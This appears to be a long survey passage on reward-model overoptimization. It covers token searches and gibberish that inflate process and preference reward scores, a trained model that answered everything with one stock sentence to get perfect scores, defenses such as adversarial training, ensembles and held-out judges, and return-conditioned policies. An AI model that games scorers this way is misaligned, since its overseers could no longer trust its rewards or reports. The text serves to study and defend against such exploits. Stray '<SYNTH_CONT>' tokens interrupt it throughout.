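An unreadable prompt isn't necessarily an exploit. In *RLPROMPT*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small network by reinforcement learning to write prompts for frozen language models. With 16 labeled examples per class, its five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy over seven classification tasks, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people and 69.5% for retraining the model's weights. Yet the prompts were often gibberish, such as "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either", which was used to change the sentiment of a sentence.

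The scores for that rewriting task came from other models, so they could have been wrong. Five annotators rated 100 outputs for content, style and fluency, and the learned prompts averaged 4.63 out of 5, compared with 4.49 for prompts written by people. The improvement was real but small. The learned prompts often transferred to other language models, but adversarial suffixes also transfer, so this alone doesn't show that a prompt is sound.

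Deng and colleagues worried about exploits in classification. If the reward is simply the probability of the right label, a search may find a prompt that makes the model very confident of one label whatever the input. Suppose half the reviews are positive, and such a prompt always gives "great", the positive label, a probability of 0.9. Its average reward is 0.45. Another prompt, which gives the right label 0.3 and the wrong one 0.05 on every review, classifies perfectly but gets only 0.3. Deng and colleagues instead reward the gap between the right label's probability and that of the most probable wrong label, with an extra factor for correct answers. Even without that factor, the perfect classifier gets 0.25 and the overconfident prompt gets about zero.

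Most of these successes depended on a good scorer. When the score is accuracy on correctly labeled examples, an odd prompt can hardly raise it without making the model better at the task, at least on those examples, but a learned scorer gives a search more to exploit.

### An attack on models that score reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution to a math problem, not just the final answer. Tiwari and colleagues tested three of them under increasing pressure. The two Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, estimate at each step the chance that the solution will succeed, and the last estimate is the total score. The third model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, is meant to identify the first wrong step, so its total is the lowest step score.

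Tiwari and colleagues first edited existing solutions without any search. Rephrasing a solution, reordering its sentences or changing its wordiness moved the average score of the two 7-billion-parameter models by at most 0.04. Inserting an unfounded assumption lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average but Skywork's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered their scores by only 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. The paper's text and its averages conflict on solutions paired with the wrong question. According to the text, Skywork reliably penalized the mismatch and Qwen mostly did not, but the average penalty was larger for Qwen (0.32) than for Skywork (0.20).

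The next test added optimized tokens to flawed solutions:

maximize over e: average of R(q, τ ⊕ e) − λ Ω(e)

R is the total score, q the problem, τ a flawed solution, and e the added material, which ⊕ joins to the solution. Without the penalty Ω, e can be any set of vectors, like a soft prompt for the scorer. A single such vector substantially raised the small Skywork model's average score across a batch of flawed solutions.

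Real text can't contain free vectors, so Tiwari and colleagues then gave every added position a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Ω is the entropy of those probabilities, and increasing its weight λ forces the probability at each position onto one token. They ran the search on eight solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME, a hard American high-school math contest, and tested the result on eight from the 2025 contest.

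| Scorer | 2024 problems, nothing added | 2024 problems, 100 tokens added | 2025 problems, nothing added | 2025 problems, 100 tokens added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-1.5B | 0.237 | 0.954 | 0.305 | 0.924 |
| Skywork-7B | 0.287 | 0.346 | 0.320 | 0.377 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.658 | 0.437 | 0.287 | 0.245 |

With only eight solutions in each set, the small differences mean little, but the jump in the first row is too large to be chance. The optimized tokens were mostly formatting and connecting words such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The score also stayed high after small changes to the tokens, which makes the exploit easier to find. For the small Skywork model, the region of high scores around the optimized tokens was 2.2 times as large as the one around random tokens.

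Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the larger Skywork model spreads its judgment over more features, and that Qwen's rule of taking the lowest step score prevents inflation. Those explanations are plausible, but the search may also have been too weak. Qwen gave higher scores with nothing added than with any of the strings found, and the larger Skywork model gave slightly lower scores with 100 added tokens than with 50. These results are therefore weak evidence of how high the best possible string would score.

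This search also edits the scorer's input directly. No generator has to produce the text, so the experiment measures how high r(x) can go rather than how high r(G(c)) can go. A frozen model asked to solve a problem probably wouldn't end its answer with 100 such tokens, although a prompt could tell it to.

### Where training succeeded and token search failed

The last test did involve a generator. Tiwari and colleagues trained the weights of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the 2024 problems, using only a process reward model's score. With the small Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, about one of the contest's 30 problems. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's abstract reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4% for these runs. Such a small model solves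 few AIME problems to begin with, so accuracy had little room to fall, and its failure to rise is the clearer sign that the training didn't work.

In the Qwen run, the model came to answer everything with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This reply got a perfect score because it contains no wrong step. Ordinary training found this plain English exploit, although token search had failed against the same scorer. Anyone could get the same result without training by telling a frozen model to answer with that sentence. The token search couldn't have found it because it only added tokens to flawed solutions, leaving the flaws in place.

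The model trained against the Skywork scorer wrote elaborate but mistaken solutions. To measure how much of the gain in score came from style, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training. They attribute the lost 43% of the gain to style. Exploitation probably accounts for more of the gain than that. Accuracy on the training problems had stayed near zero, so most of the remaining 57% can't have come from correct solutions either.

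### How high gibberish can score

Preference models for general conversation have similar weaknesses. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which had ranked first on a public test of reward models, in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They trained a language model to raise the score, but used a fixed random table to replace each token it wrote with another before scoring the text. This turned fluent sentences into gibberish, so the attack no longer had to stay within natural language.

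On 100 test prompts, answers from OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 17.48 on average, and the optimized gibberish scored 43.78. All 800 gibberish responses beat the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat the GPT-5 answer. The scrambled text also scored badly before training, at −18.15. Text therefore doesn't score highly just because it is unfamiliar, and the attack needs a search to find the rare patterns that score highly, much as in the calculation with √d.

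The patterns can be specific. In a variant of the attack, responses cut to 1,792 tokens scored about 7, while the full 2,048-token responses scored above 30. A length limit would have stopped those responses, though a search under the limit might have found others.

Kwa and colleagues had found much less with their token search on Starling 7B-alpha, where the best string scored 2.24, about 2.6 points above the average for ordinary text. They cautioned that they had covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and that a stronger search might do better. Zhang and colleagues used a stronger search, but on a different scorer, so the two scales aren't strictly comparable.

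Even so, the gibberish doesn't show that the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed in the sense that matters to Kwa and colleagues, because that depends on how often ordinary text gets such scores. Suppose the gibberish is so repetitive that each token is only 2 nats improbable under an ordinary language model. A 2,048-token response is then improbable by 4,096 nats. Using it 1% of the time would add about 41 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score of GPT-5's answers by only 0.26 points. Any reasonable KL penalty would rule that out. Zhang and colleagues trained without such a penalty, and a search over a conditioning input usually has none either. If a frozen model can copy a string from its prompt, it can output that string even if the string would usually be very improbable.

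Light-tailed errors aren't enough to make a scorer safe. The guarantee that Kwa and colleagues prove also requires errors to be independent of quality, and they doubt that real errors are. In their counterexample, errors average zero at every level of quality but occur only in middling outputs. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, and outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have errors with a standard deviation of 2. A score of 10 could come from an output of quality 10 or from a middling output with a very large error. The large error is more likely by a factor of more than 10¹⁵, so selecting for extreme scores returns almost only middling outputs. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured.

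### A generator's hidden states as the input

The most direct test of the adversarial view would optimize a soft prompt or a generator's hidden states against a preference model, and none of these experiments does that. *Seek in the Dark* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes close with a method called LatentSeek. For each math problem, LatentSeek adjusts the vectors from which a frozen language model picks the tokens in the opening part of its solution. The model then writes the rest and scores the whole solution itself. The search uses that score to estimate how to change the vectors, and stops once the score is high enough or after about ten rounds.

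LatentSeek raised average accuracy over five models from 73.4% to 83.3% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while best-of-n sampling reached 80.5%. On the harder MATH-500 set, it raised accuracy from 60.8% to 64.6%. These were real gains in correct answers, even though some of the reasoning made no sense to human readers. Part of the improvement may come from formatting. One small model got 68% of the GSM8K problems right with one answer format and 15% with another, and LatentSeek raised the lower figure to 44%.

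The test puts little pressure on the scorer. The search usually took fewer than three rounds, and every change had to pass through tokens before it could affect the score. Li and colleagues also left most of the solution unchanged, partly because too many changes could produce incoherent text that the scorer can't rate reliably. When they replaced self-scoring with a perfect check of the answer, the average gain over ordinary step-by-step answers was 19 points, more than self-scoring achieved on any of the three benchmarks. This suggests that the scorer limited the results more than the hidden states did, although some of the difference is expected because a search with a perfect check can continue until it finds the right answer.

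### Can fluency or better training close the gap?

Requiring fluent text is an obvious defense, but its benefit for prompts is uncertain. Wen and colleagues added a small fluency term to PEZ and moved the resulting prompts from GPT-2 Large to a model with 6.7 billion parameters. Accuracy was 72.4% with the term and 71.7% without it, a difference well within the margin of error. Deng and colleagues imposed a much stricter constraint on their sentence-rewriting prompts. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, dropped from about 254,000 to 82, but the score for preserving the original content fell from 72.1 to 52.4. Someone searching for a high score will be tempted to loosen a constraint that lowers it this much.

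The constraint can also fail. Khashabi and colleagues point out that if a search rewards a soft prompt for having fluent nearest words, it can find one that solves the task while those words describe something else. Requiring real tokens in the prompt prevents this but still allows fluent exploits, such as the sentence that earned a perfect score from the Qwen model, which would pass any fluency test. A fluency check on the output is worth having, because it would probably have caught the gibberish that Zhang and colleagues reported, but it can't distinguish a good argument from a well-written bad one.

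Another defense is to train the scorer on its own failures. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, propose a method called Adv-RM, which trains an attacking model against two reward models at once:

maximize: R₁(x, y) − λ R₂(x, y), while R₁(x, y) stays above a threshold

R₁ is the target, x is the prompt and y is the response. A response that the target rates high and the other model rates very low is probably one of the target's errors. The attack found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to responses that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest, with 340 billion parameters, to text without punctuation. Between 79% and 100% of the attacks succeeded, meaning that the target preferred the attacking response and human judges preferred an ordinary one.

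Bukharin and colleagues then add about 1,000 such failures to the training data as rejected responses and train a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the same attack no longer worked. Reinforcement learning against the hardened model kept improving on the starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. The best quality reached along the way rose only slightly, so the main benefit is that engineers can train for longer before overoptimization sets in. The whole process takes 672 hours on A100 graphics processors, compared with 224 for the standard one.

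Adv-RM can only find errors on which the two reward models disagree, so it misses responses that both overrate. Disagreement also barely tracks quality among ordinary responses, where the correlation was −0.05, compared with −0.70 among responses produced by the attack. Adv-RM is therefore better at finding severe failures than mild ones, such as a preference for certain vocabulary.

A model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to others. Bukharin and colleagues searched within the kind of text that a language model naturally writes, while Zhang and colleagues found their high scores outside that kind of text. They didn't test a reward model hardened by Adv-RM, and they leave adversarial training on their own gibberish to future work.

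## The view that the scorer's errors and the reach of the search decide

On a third view, whether a higher score means better outputs depends on which outputs the scorer overrates and whether the search can make those outputs common. Neither freezing the weights nor searching over inputs settles this. Even a weak search can do great harm if a serious scoring error is easy to reach, and a strong search is harmless if the scorer is right about every output the search can reach.

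Wahi sets out this view most explicitly, in a framework that compares weights, selection and prompts. The framework consists of definitions, short proofs and a calculation on five invented outputs. It includes no new experiments on language models, so it can show what is possible but not how often it happens.

### What a limit on distance guarantees

Let π₀ be the original model and π the model after optimization, whatever method produced the change. Wahi measures overrating by the gap between the average score and the average true quality:

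g(π) = E[score] − E[true quality], with outputs drawn from π

The gap is meaningful only if both quantities use the same scale. Any method with a fixed budget, such as a maximum prompt length, can produce only certain policies. The largest gap among those policies is the worst overrating the method could reach, though a particular search may never find it.

Wahi then assumes an "error envelope", a function ε that never decreases and satisfies |g(π)| ≤ ε(d), where d is the KL divergence of π from π₀. If a method can't move the model more than D nats from π₀, its gap can't exceed ε(D). The proof takes only a few lines because the assumption already contains most of the result. For a real scorer, nobody knows the envelope in advance, and estimating it is a separate experimental problem.

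When the errors all lie in a range of width M, the inequality used earlier for best-of-n sampling gives a concrete limit:

|g(π) − g(π₀)| ≤ M × √(d/2)

When a distribution changes, the average of any quantity with range M changes by at most M times the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event. Pinsker's inequality bounds this distance by √(d/2), so with M = 1 and d = 0.02, the gap can change by at most 0.1.

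Wahi's other general result is that if one method can produce every policy that another can, its largest gap is at least as large as the other's. This is true by definition, but people often assume the condition holds. Retrained weights can reproduce the effect of every prompt only if the training method is flexible enough, and even then a prompt search may find an exploit that training misses.

Distance from the original model can't replace that condition. In Wahi's counterexample, all three outputs are worthless, but the scorer wrongly gives the second a score of 1. Each of two methods can either leave the model unchanged or produce one other policy from the table, which is "far" for the first method and "near" for the second.

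| Policy | Probabilities of the three outputs | KL divergence (nats) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Far | 0.700, 0.150, 0.150 | 0.280 | 0.150 |
| Near | 0.333, 0.400, 0.267 | 0.013 | 0.400 |

The far policy moves about 21 times as far in nats as the near policy, but it moves away from the overrated output rather than towards it. The near policy raises the gap by 0.067, close to the maximum of 0.082 that the bound allows for it, so even a tiny move towards the overrated output can produce most of the permitted increase.

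### One restricted prompt and two flawed scorers

Wahi's five-output calculation is the one in which a restricted prompt helped with one flawed scorer and did harm with another. These numbers explain the difference:

| Output | Original probability | True quality | Scorer A | Scorer B | Prompt feature f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 | −1 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
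| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 1 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 2 |

Scorer A overrates the rare outputs d and e, and scorer B overrates the common output a. The stand-in for a prompt multiplies each probability by exp(t × f) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The search picks the t from −2 to 2 that gives the highest average score. Before any search, the average true quality is 0.309.

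With scorer A, the search chooses t = 2. This multiplies the weight of e by 55 and that of c by only 7.4, but c was 32 times as common as e to begin with. The good output c ends up with 47% of the probability and the exploit e with 11%, so true quality rises to 0.603. Best-of-n sampling reaches a higher quality, 0.680, with 8 samples, but falls to 0.290 with 100. It approaches 0.100 as n grows, because e has the top score and a large enough sample almost always contains it.

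The limit on t keeps the prompt from getting much worse here. True quality peaks at about 0.608 near t = 1.75, so the search has already gone slightly past the best value. If t could go up to 4, the average score would rise from 0.79 to 0.92, but true quality would drop to 0.40.

With scorer B, the search chooses t = −2, because a has the highest score and is the only output with a negative feature. The probability of a rises from 50% to 92%, and true quality falls to 0.042. Best-of-n is no safer, since drawing one extra sample lowers true quality from 0.309 to 0.179.

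The prompt moves the model 1.22 nats under scorer A and 0.44 nats under scorer B, so the longer move is the beneficial one. The bound allows the gap to grow by 0.78 under A and 0.44 under B, and it actually grows by 0.20 and 0.39. A limit on distance would have been needed most under scorer B, where only a very tight one would have helped.

Real systems often combine methods, and Wahi warns that a prompt can make an exploit common enough for selection to find. Suppose an exploit with the top score appears once in 10,000 outputs, and a new prompt makes it appear once in 100. Picking the best of 100 samples then returns the exploit 63% of the time, compared with 1% under the old prompt. The best-of-n bound still holds, but only relative to the model with the new prompt.

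### The overoptimization curve

The familiar pattern of true quality rising and then falling comes from Gao and colleagues. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the measure of true quality. They also used it to label 100,000 comparisons, and trained smaller scorers, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of them. They could then optimize against a small scorer and check the results with the large one.

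Let s be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. The gain in true quality followed these formulas:

best-of-n: s × (a − b × s)

reinforcement learning: s × (a − b × log s)

The constants a and b depend on the scorer and the method. Roughly, a reflects how fast quality improves at first, and b how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at s = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from experiments with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

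Larger scorers had a smaller b, and more training data also helped, although scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the model being optimized mattered less. True quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the gap between score and quality was nearly the same. This fits the third view, because the scorer seems to have determined where the curve turned. However, the experiments compared only two sizes of the optimized model and covered only best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues leave guided generation and decision transformers to future work.

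They also found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the quality of every response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A response that appears in no comparison is then average, as far as anyone can tell, so only responses in the comparisons can contribute to the gain. The best of N normal draws is about σ√(2 log N) above average. A limit of K nats restricts the gain in a similar way, and together the two restrictions give

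gain in true quality ≤ σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pm) } )

where m is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by only about 2.3 nats.

The model ignores the important fact that a real scorer learns about similar responses from each comparison. Even so, the predicted shape fitted well when Aouad and colleagues tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons, and the formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. In these tests, a model with 70 billion parameters defined true quality, and the scorers had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

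### Choosing how hard to search

If quality peaks and then falls, an engineer wants to stop at the peak. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, work out where that is for methods that select among samples. Let q(u) be the true quality at rank u, where u again runs from 0 for the worst score to 1 for the best. Averaging q over the best-of-n density n × uⁿ⁻¹ and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the peak:

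∫ q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × uⁿ⁻¹ du = 0, with u from 0 to 1

According to their main theorem, average quality changes direction at most once as n grows. It can therefore rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. Suppose samples are worthless in the bottom half of the ranking, perfect from there to the 99th percentile, worthless from there to the 99.99th, and perfect above that. Average quality is then 0.49 with one sample, 0.92 with five, 0.06 with 500 and 0.99 with 50,000, so it changes direction twice. The proof wrongly applies a result about fixed functions to one that changes with the number of samples. The theorem holds if quality changes direction at most once along the ranking, which is true for both of Wahi's scorers.

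Khalaf and colleagues also predict the pattern from whether quality is rising or falling at each end of the ranking. For scorer B, it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, so quality should first rise and then fall as the search draws more samples. But the peak is at about half a sample, and a real search draws at least one, so only the fall is observable.

They propose two gentler alternatives to best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n samples and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the scores have no effect, and at very high λ the method is ordinary best-of-n. The best λ is the one at which score and true quality are uncorrelated among the selected outputs. At lower λ, higher-scoring outputs are still better on average, so raising λ helps. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of samples and keeps the best. If the scores are uniformly distributed,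 its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the lowest possible for the same average score.

In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues set the score equal to true quality except in the top 5%, where a higher score meant lower quality. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-n with the right λ gave about 10% higher quality than ordinary best-of-n. They also tried scorers trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where quality would otherwise rise and then fall, choosing the right setting avoided the fall. Some scorers conflicted with true quality from the start, and for those the best choice was to ignore the score.

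The tuning procedure, HedgeTune, needs measurements of true quality for a sample of outputs, either from people or from a better but more expensive scorer. It looks for a point where the derivative of quality is zero, so it could return the wrong point if the quality curve has more than one turning point. Plotting the whole curve from the same sample would prevent that. The method applies directly to picking the best of several random noise vectors for a diffusion model. It doesn't cover gradient search over noise or repeated rewriting of a prompt, since neither draws its candidates from a fixed distribution.

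### Using several scorers

Another response is to combine several scorers so that they are harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five scorers that differed only in the random seed used for training on preferences. They combined the scores in three ways: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With up to 12,500 samples, best-of-n didn't overoptimize against the lowest score or the penalized average, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. It did overoptimize against the plain average with those wrong labels. Reinforcement learning also needed a small KL penalty to avoid overoptimization.

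Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preferences from people rather than from a reward model. For each task and model size, they trained 25 scorers, starting from five models pretrained with different random seeds. The scorers were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two scorers from different starting models ranked a different response first out of 16 more than half the time.

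The scorers' starting models therefore matter. On a summarization task, another scorer rated the output chosen by a single scorer higher than an ordinary summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% when an ensemble of scorers with the same starting model chose the output, and to 90% when the ensemble's scorers came from five different starting models.

Even the more varied ensemble had exploits that all its members rewarded. After reinforcement learning against it, about half of a chat assistant's answers contained lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the source, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a summary with few claims has few errors. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members' scores differ on borderline cases but share the same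 errors far from the training data. They found these exploits by changing weights, but a prompt could include a short instruction to write lists or longer summaries.

If J scorers have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent scorers would:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1) × ρ)

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured such correlations for language models acting as judges. On RewardBench, a public test of preference judgments, the errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42. Six of these models were equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges. At that correlation, the formula gives at most 2.4 independent judges, however many similar models join the panel. Adding five models with downloadable weights to the original six doubled the equivalent number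 from 1.9 to 3.8, because their errors were less similar to those of the leading models.

Other tests of judges had similar results. *OSReward* (2026) found that judges of computer-using agents fail on the same hard cases, and that a vote among the top three beats the best single judge by only about one percentage point. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain average of judges' scores did no better in training than the best judge alone. Giving more weight to confident judges and dropping responses on which the judges disagreed worked better than any single judge.

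Dropping disputed responses can't remove an error that all judges share. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that it is impossible to detect such an error from the judges' scores alone. If an answer's true quality were two points lower and every judge overrated it by two points more, the scores and the disagreement between judges would stay the same. Adding more judges with the same bias doesn't help either. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that as the number of scorers grows, optimizing their average converges to the result of optimizing what their scores have in common, including the errors.

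### Keeping a scorer out of the search

A held-out scorer, which checks the results but never guides the search, can catch exploits that are specific to the scorer in use. It is less useful if the two scorers have a common origin. Eisenstein and colleagues found that scorers built from the same starting model rated the winning outputs too highly. A larger evaluator trained on the same preference data also missed some of the overoptimization they found using PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those data.

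The held-out scorer's errors can also look like errors shared by the whole ensemble. If the scorer underrates an answer, every member of the ensemble appears to overrate it. Afrin and Shihab recommend comparing the ensemble with two outside measures whose errors are independent, so that the errors of one can't be mistaken for errors of the other. This works best when the two measures differ in kind, such as an exact check of the answer and a language model's judgment.

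Wahi adds that held-out inputs and held-out scorers detect different failures. New inputs reveal whether a prompt overfits the examples used in the search, but if the same biased judge scores them, a prompt that exploits its bias will still look good. A second judge may expose the exploit, but using it on the old inputs can't show whether the prompt works on new ones. An engineer needs both checks and should not use either to choose between prompts, because even a single average score leaks information if it is used in the search often enough.

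### Does this view predict anything?

The main objection to the third view is that it predicts little until someone knows the scorer's errors. The view's defenders can explain a good result by saying that the search could not reach the errors, and a bad one by saying that it could. Used this way, the view is close to a truism that no experiment could refute.

A judge can agree with people on nearly every test example and still have a rare blind spot that a search will find, so ordinary accuracy figures don't show whether it can be exploited. The kind of mistake also matters. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a poor output with only a middling score can slow down weight training, because the model may get stuck near it on the way to something better.

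The best reply is that engineers can measure the relevant errors before they optimize. Monteiro Paes and colleagues do this for the exponential reweighting that penalized training aims for. If w is the factor exp(r/β) / Z by which it multiplies an output's probability, the resulting change in average true quality q is

E[w × q] − E[q], with outputs drawn from the original model

Every term in this expression can be estimated from ordinary outputs, so an engineer can sample some, measure each one's score and true quality, and calculate whether optimization would help. In tests of how quickly the estimates settle, which used the same reward for optimization and evaluation, fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough, though weaker penalties required more. HedgeTune can be used to make the same calculation for selection, and the formula of Aouad and colleagues gives a rough limit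 from the amount of preference data alone.

This reply works for searches that reweight ordinary outputs, but not for every other kind. If an exploit occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a sample of 1,000 will miss it 90% of the time. Gradient search over noise or soft prompts can also reach outputs that no ordinary sample would contain. In those cases, someone has to check the outputs the search finds, and check again as the search gets stronger.

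The view at least explains why engineers can't rely on a single kind of defense. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), the survey Wahi builds on, argues that in training, weaker optimization doesn't fix an unreliable score, and a better score may still fail under excessive optimization.

### Where the three views disagree

The three views lead to different expectations on four questions that experiments can address.

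| Question | If a frozen model limits exploits | If input search is an attack | If errors and reach decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens when the input goes past the training range, as with a return target above every recorded return? | The model keeps producing familiar behavior, and the gains level off | The search finds inputs that produce strange, high-scoring outputs | It depends on what the model does there and whether the scorer misjudges it |
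| Can an engineer trust the scorer's gradient? | Mostly, because the generator can't produce most of the changes that only fool the scorer | No, because the gradient leads to the scorer's flaws | Only while the outputs stay where the scorer is accurate |
| Is it enough to stay near ordinary inputs? | Yes | No, because small changes can be enough | Only if the scorer doesn't badly overrate any output that such inputs can make common |
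| Is readable text safer than vectors or noise? | Yes, because a short text holds little information and resembles the training data | Not by much, because fluent exploits exist | It is easier to inspect, but unsafe if a short instruction can ask for something the scorer overrates |

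## Return targets and latent goals set beyond the training data

A return target is the easiest conditioning input to push past its training range, because a user only has to raise a single number. But if the target is higher than any return in the training data, the policy was trained without any example of how to reach it.

### How a policy learns to follow a target

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, train such a policy on a fixed collection of recorded runs. They label every step of a run with its return-to-go, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end. A run with rewards of 2, 0 and 3 gets the labels 5, 3 and 3. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then learns to predict the recorded action from the state, the return-to-go and the steps just before. The network learns only which actions tended to go with which totals, because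 training does not favor high returns.

To use the policy, someone picks a target for the whole run. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just earned:

new target = old target − reward earned

A user who asks for 5 and earns 2 on the first step is therefore asking for 3 from then on.

Conditioning on a target return can work very well when the target is within the range of the training data. In one test, an agent had to pick up a key in one room, cross an empty room and open a door in a third. It earned a reward only if it reached the door with the key. Random actions succeeded 3.1% of the time. A policy trained on 10,000 random runs succeeded 94.6% of the time when conditioned on success, while plain imitation of the same runs succeeded 1.6% of the time. The rare successes were enough because they depended on the agent's own choices, and by Bayes' rule, conditioning on success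 gives those choices more weight.

Much of the decision transformer's benefit can come from imitating the best runs. On eight robot-control datasets, imitating only the top 10% of the data worked about as well on average as the decision transformer. On Atari games, where there was much less data, the decision transformer did far better, apparently because it also learned from the weaker runs.

### Asking for more than the data contain

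When Chen and colleagues varied the target return, the return the policy achieved correlated strongly with the target on every task, and matched it almost exactly on Pong and two of the simulated robots. On the Atari game Seaquest, they set targets above the best return in the dataset and concluded that the policy can sometimes extrapolate. But the policy scored only 2.5 on Seaquest in the main comparison, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a professional gamer gets 100, so beating the best recorded run may have required only doing familiar things more consistently.

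Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, asked for an expert's return from policies that had often learned from much weaker data. They tested the decision transformer and RvS, a simpler policy whose network receives only the current state and the average reward wanted per remaining step. The return RvS achieved typically rose with the target until the target neared the best return in the data, then dropped sharply. The decision transformer's return stayed roughly level.

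The table shows scores when the model is asked for expert performance, on a scale where 0 is random behavior and 100 is an expert. "Medium" data come from a policy about a third as good as an expert. "Replay" data contain what an agent did while learning to reach that level. CWBC is Nguyen, Zheng and Grover's proposed remedy.

| Training data | RvS | RvS with CWBC | Decision transformer | Decision transformer with CWBC |
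|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium | 73.3 | 73.6 | 71.5 | 70.4 |
| Walker, replay | 54.0 | 72.8 | 53.4 | 60.5 |
| Halfcheetah, medium | 16.2 | 42.2 | 42.5 | 41.6 |
| Halfcheetah, replay | −0.4 | 40.4 | 34.5 | 36.9 |
| Average of nine datasets | 64.6 | 76.5 | 66.7 | 71.9 |

RvS trained on the Halfcheetah replay data did no better than random when conditioned on expert performance. The score collapsed along with the behavior, so this is not an exploit.

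Nguyen, Zheng and Grover suspected that the decision transformer avoids the collapse by ignoring the target return. It receives returns and states as separate tokens, so its attention layers can give the return tokens almost no weight. To test this, they merged each return with its state into a single token, which kept the network from ignoring the return. Performance then followed the target closely but degraded quickly once the target went out of range.

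Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, measured this insensitivity to the target. In a decision transformer that controlled a simulated four-legged "ant", the first attention layer gave the return tokens very little weight. The target had little control over the behavior: at every target they tried, the return-to-go ended far below zero, meaning the policy earned much more than the user had asked for. Their redesign processes the returns separately, so that the network has to use them. It reduced the average gap between requested and achieved returns by 54.9% on simulated robots and 34.4% on Atari games. A policy that responds more closely to its target may also be easier to disrupt with an extreme one, as the merged-token version was.

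CWBC instead changes the training, showing the network high-return runs more often. For RvS, it also takes the top 5% of runs, raises their return labels above the highest in the dataset, and trains the policy to take the recorded actions under those labels. Given an impossible target, the policy then roughly matches the best recorded runs. Under the first view, a frozen model should already behave this way, but RvS did so only after the extra training. An engineer could also cap the target, but the best cap was 80% of the highest recorded return on one Walker dataset and 100% on two others, so finding it would mean running the policy and measuring the results.

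In a study of a walking robot, an out-of-range target did raise the score. O'Mahoney, Mitchell and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Adaptation of Quadruped Locomotion using Diffusion Models*, trained a diffusion model to produce a four-legged robot's movements, conditioned on a return for moving at a chosen velocity. In one version, the training returns ran from 0.07 to 0.68, and the researchers set a target of 1. The average reward rose from 0.56 without a target to 0.83, nearly matching the 0.85 they got after rescaling the training returns to run from 0 to 1. However, the robot's runs ended early 0.57 times on average, compared with 0.16 for the rescaled version. The reward measured only velocity, so it did not reflect this instability.

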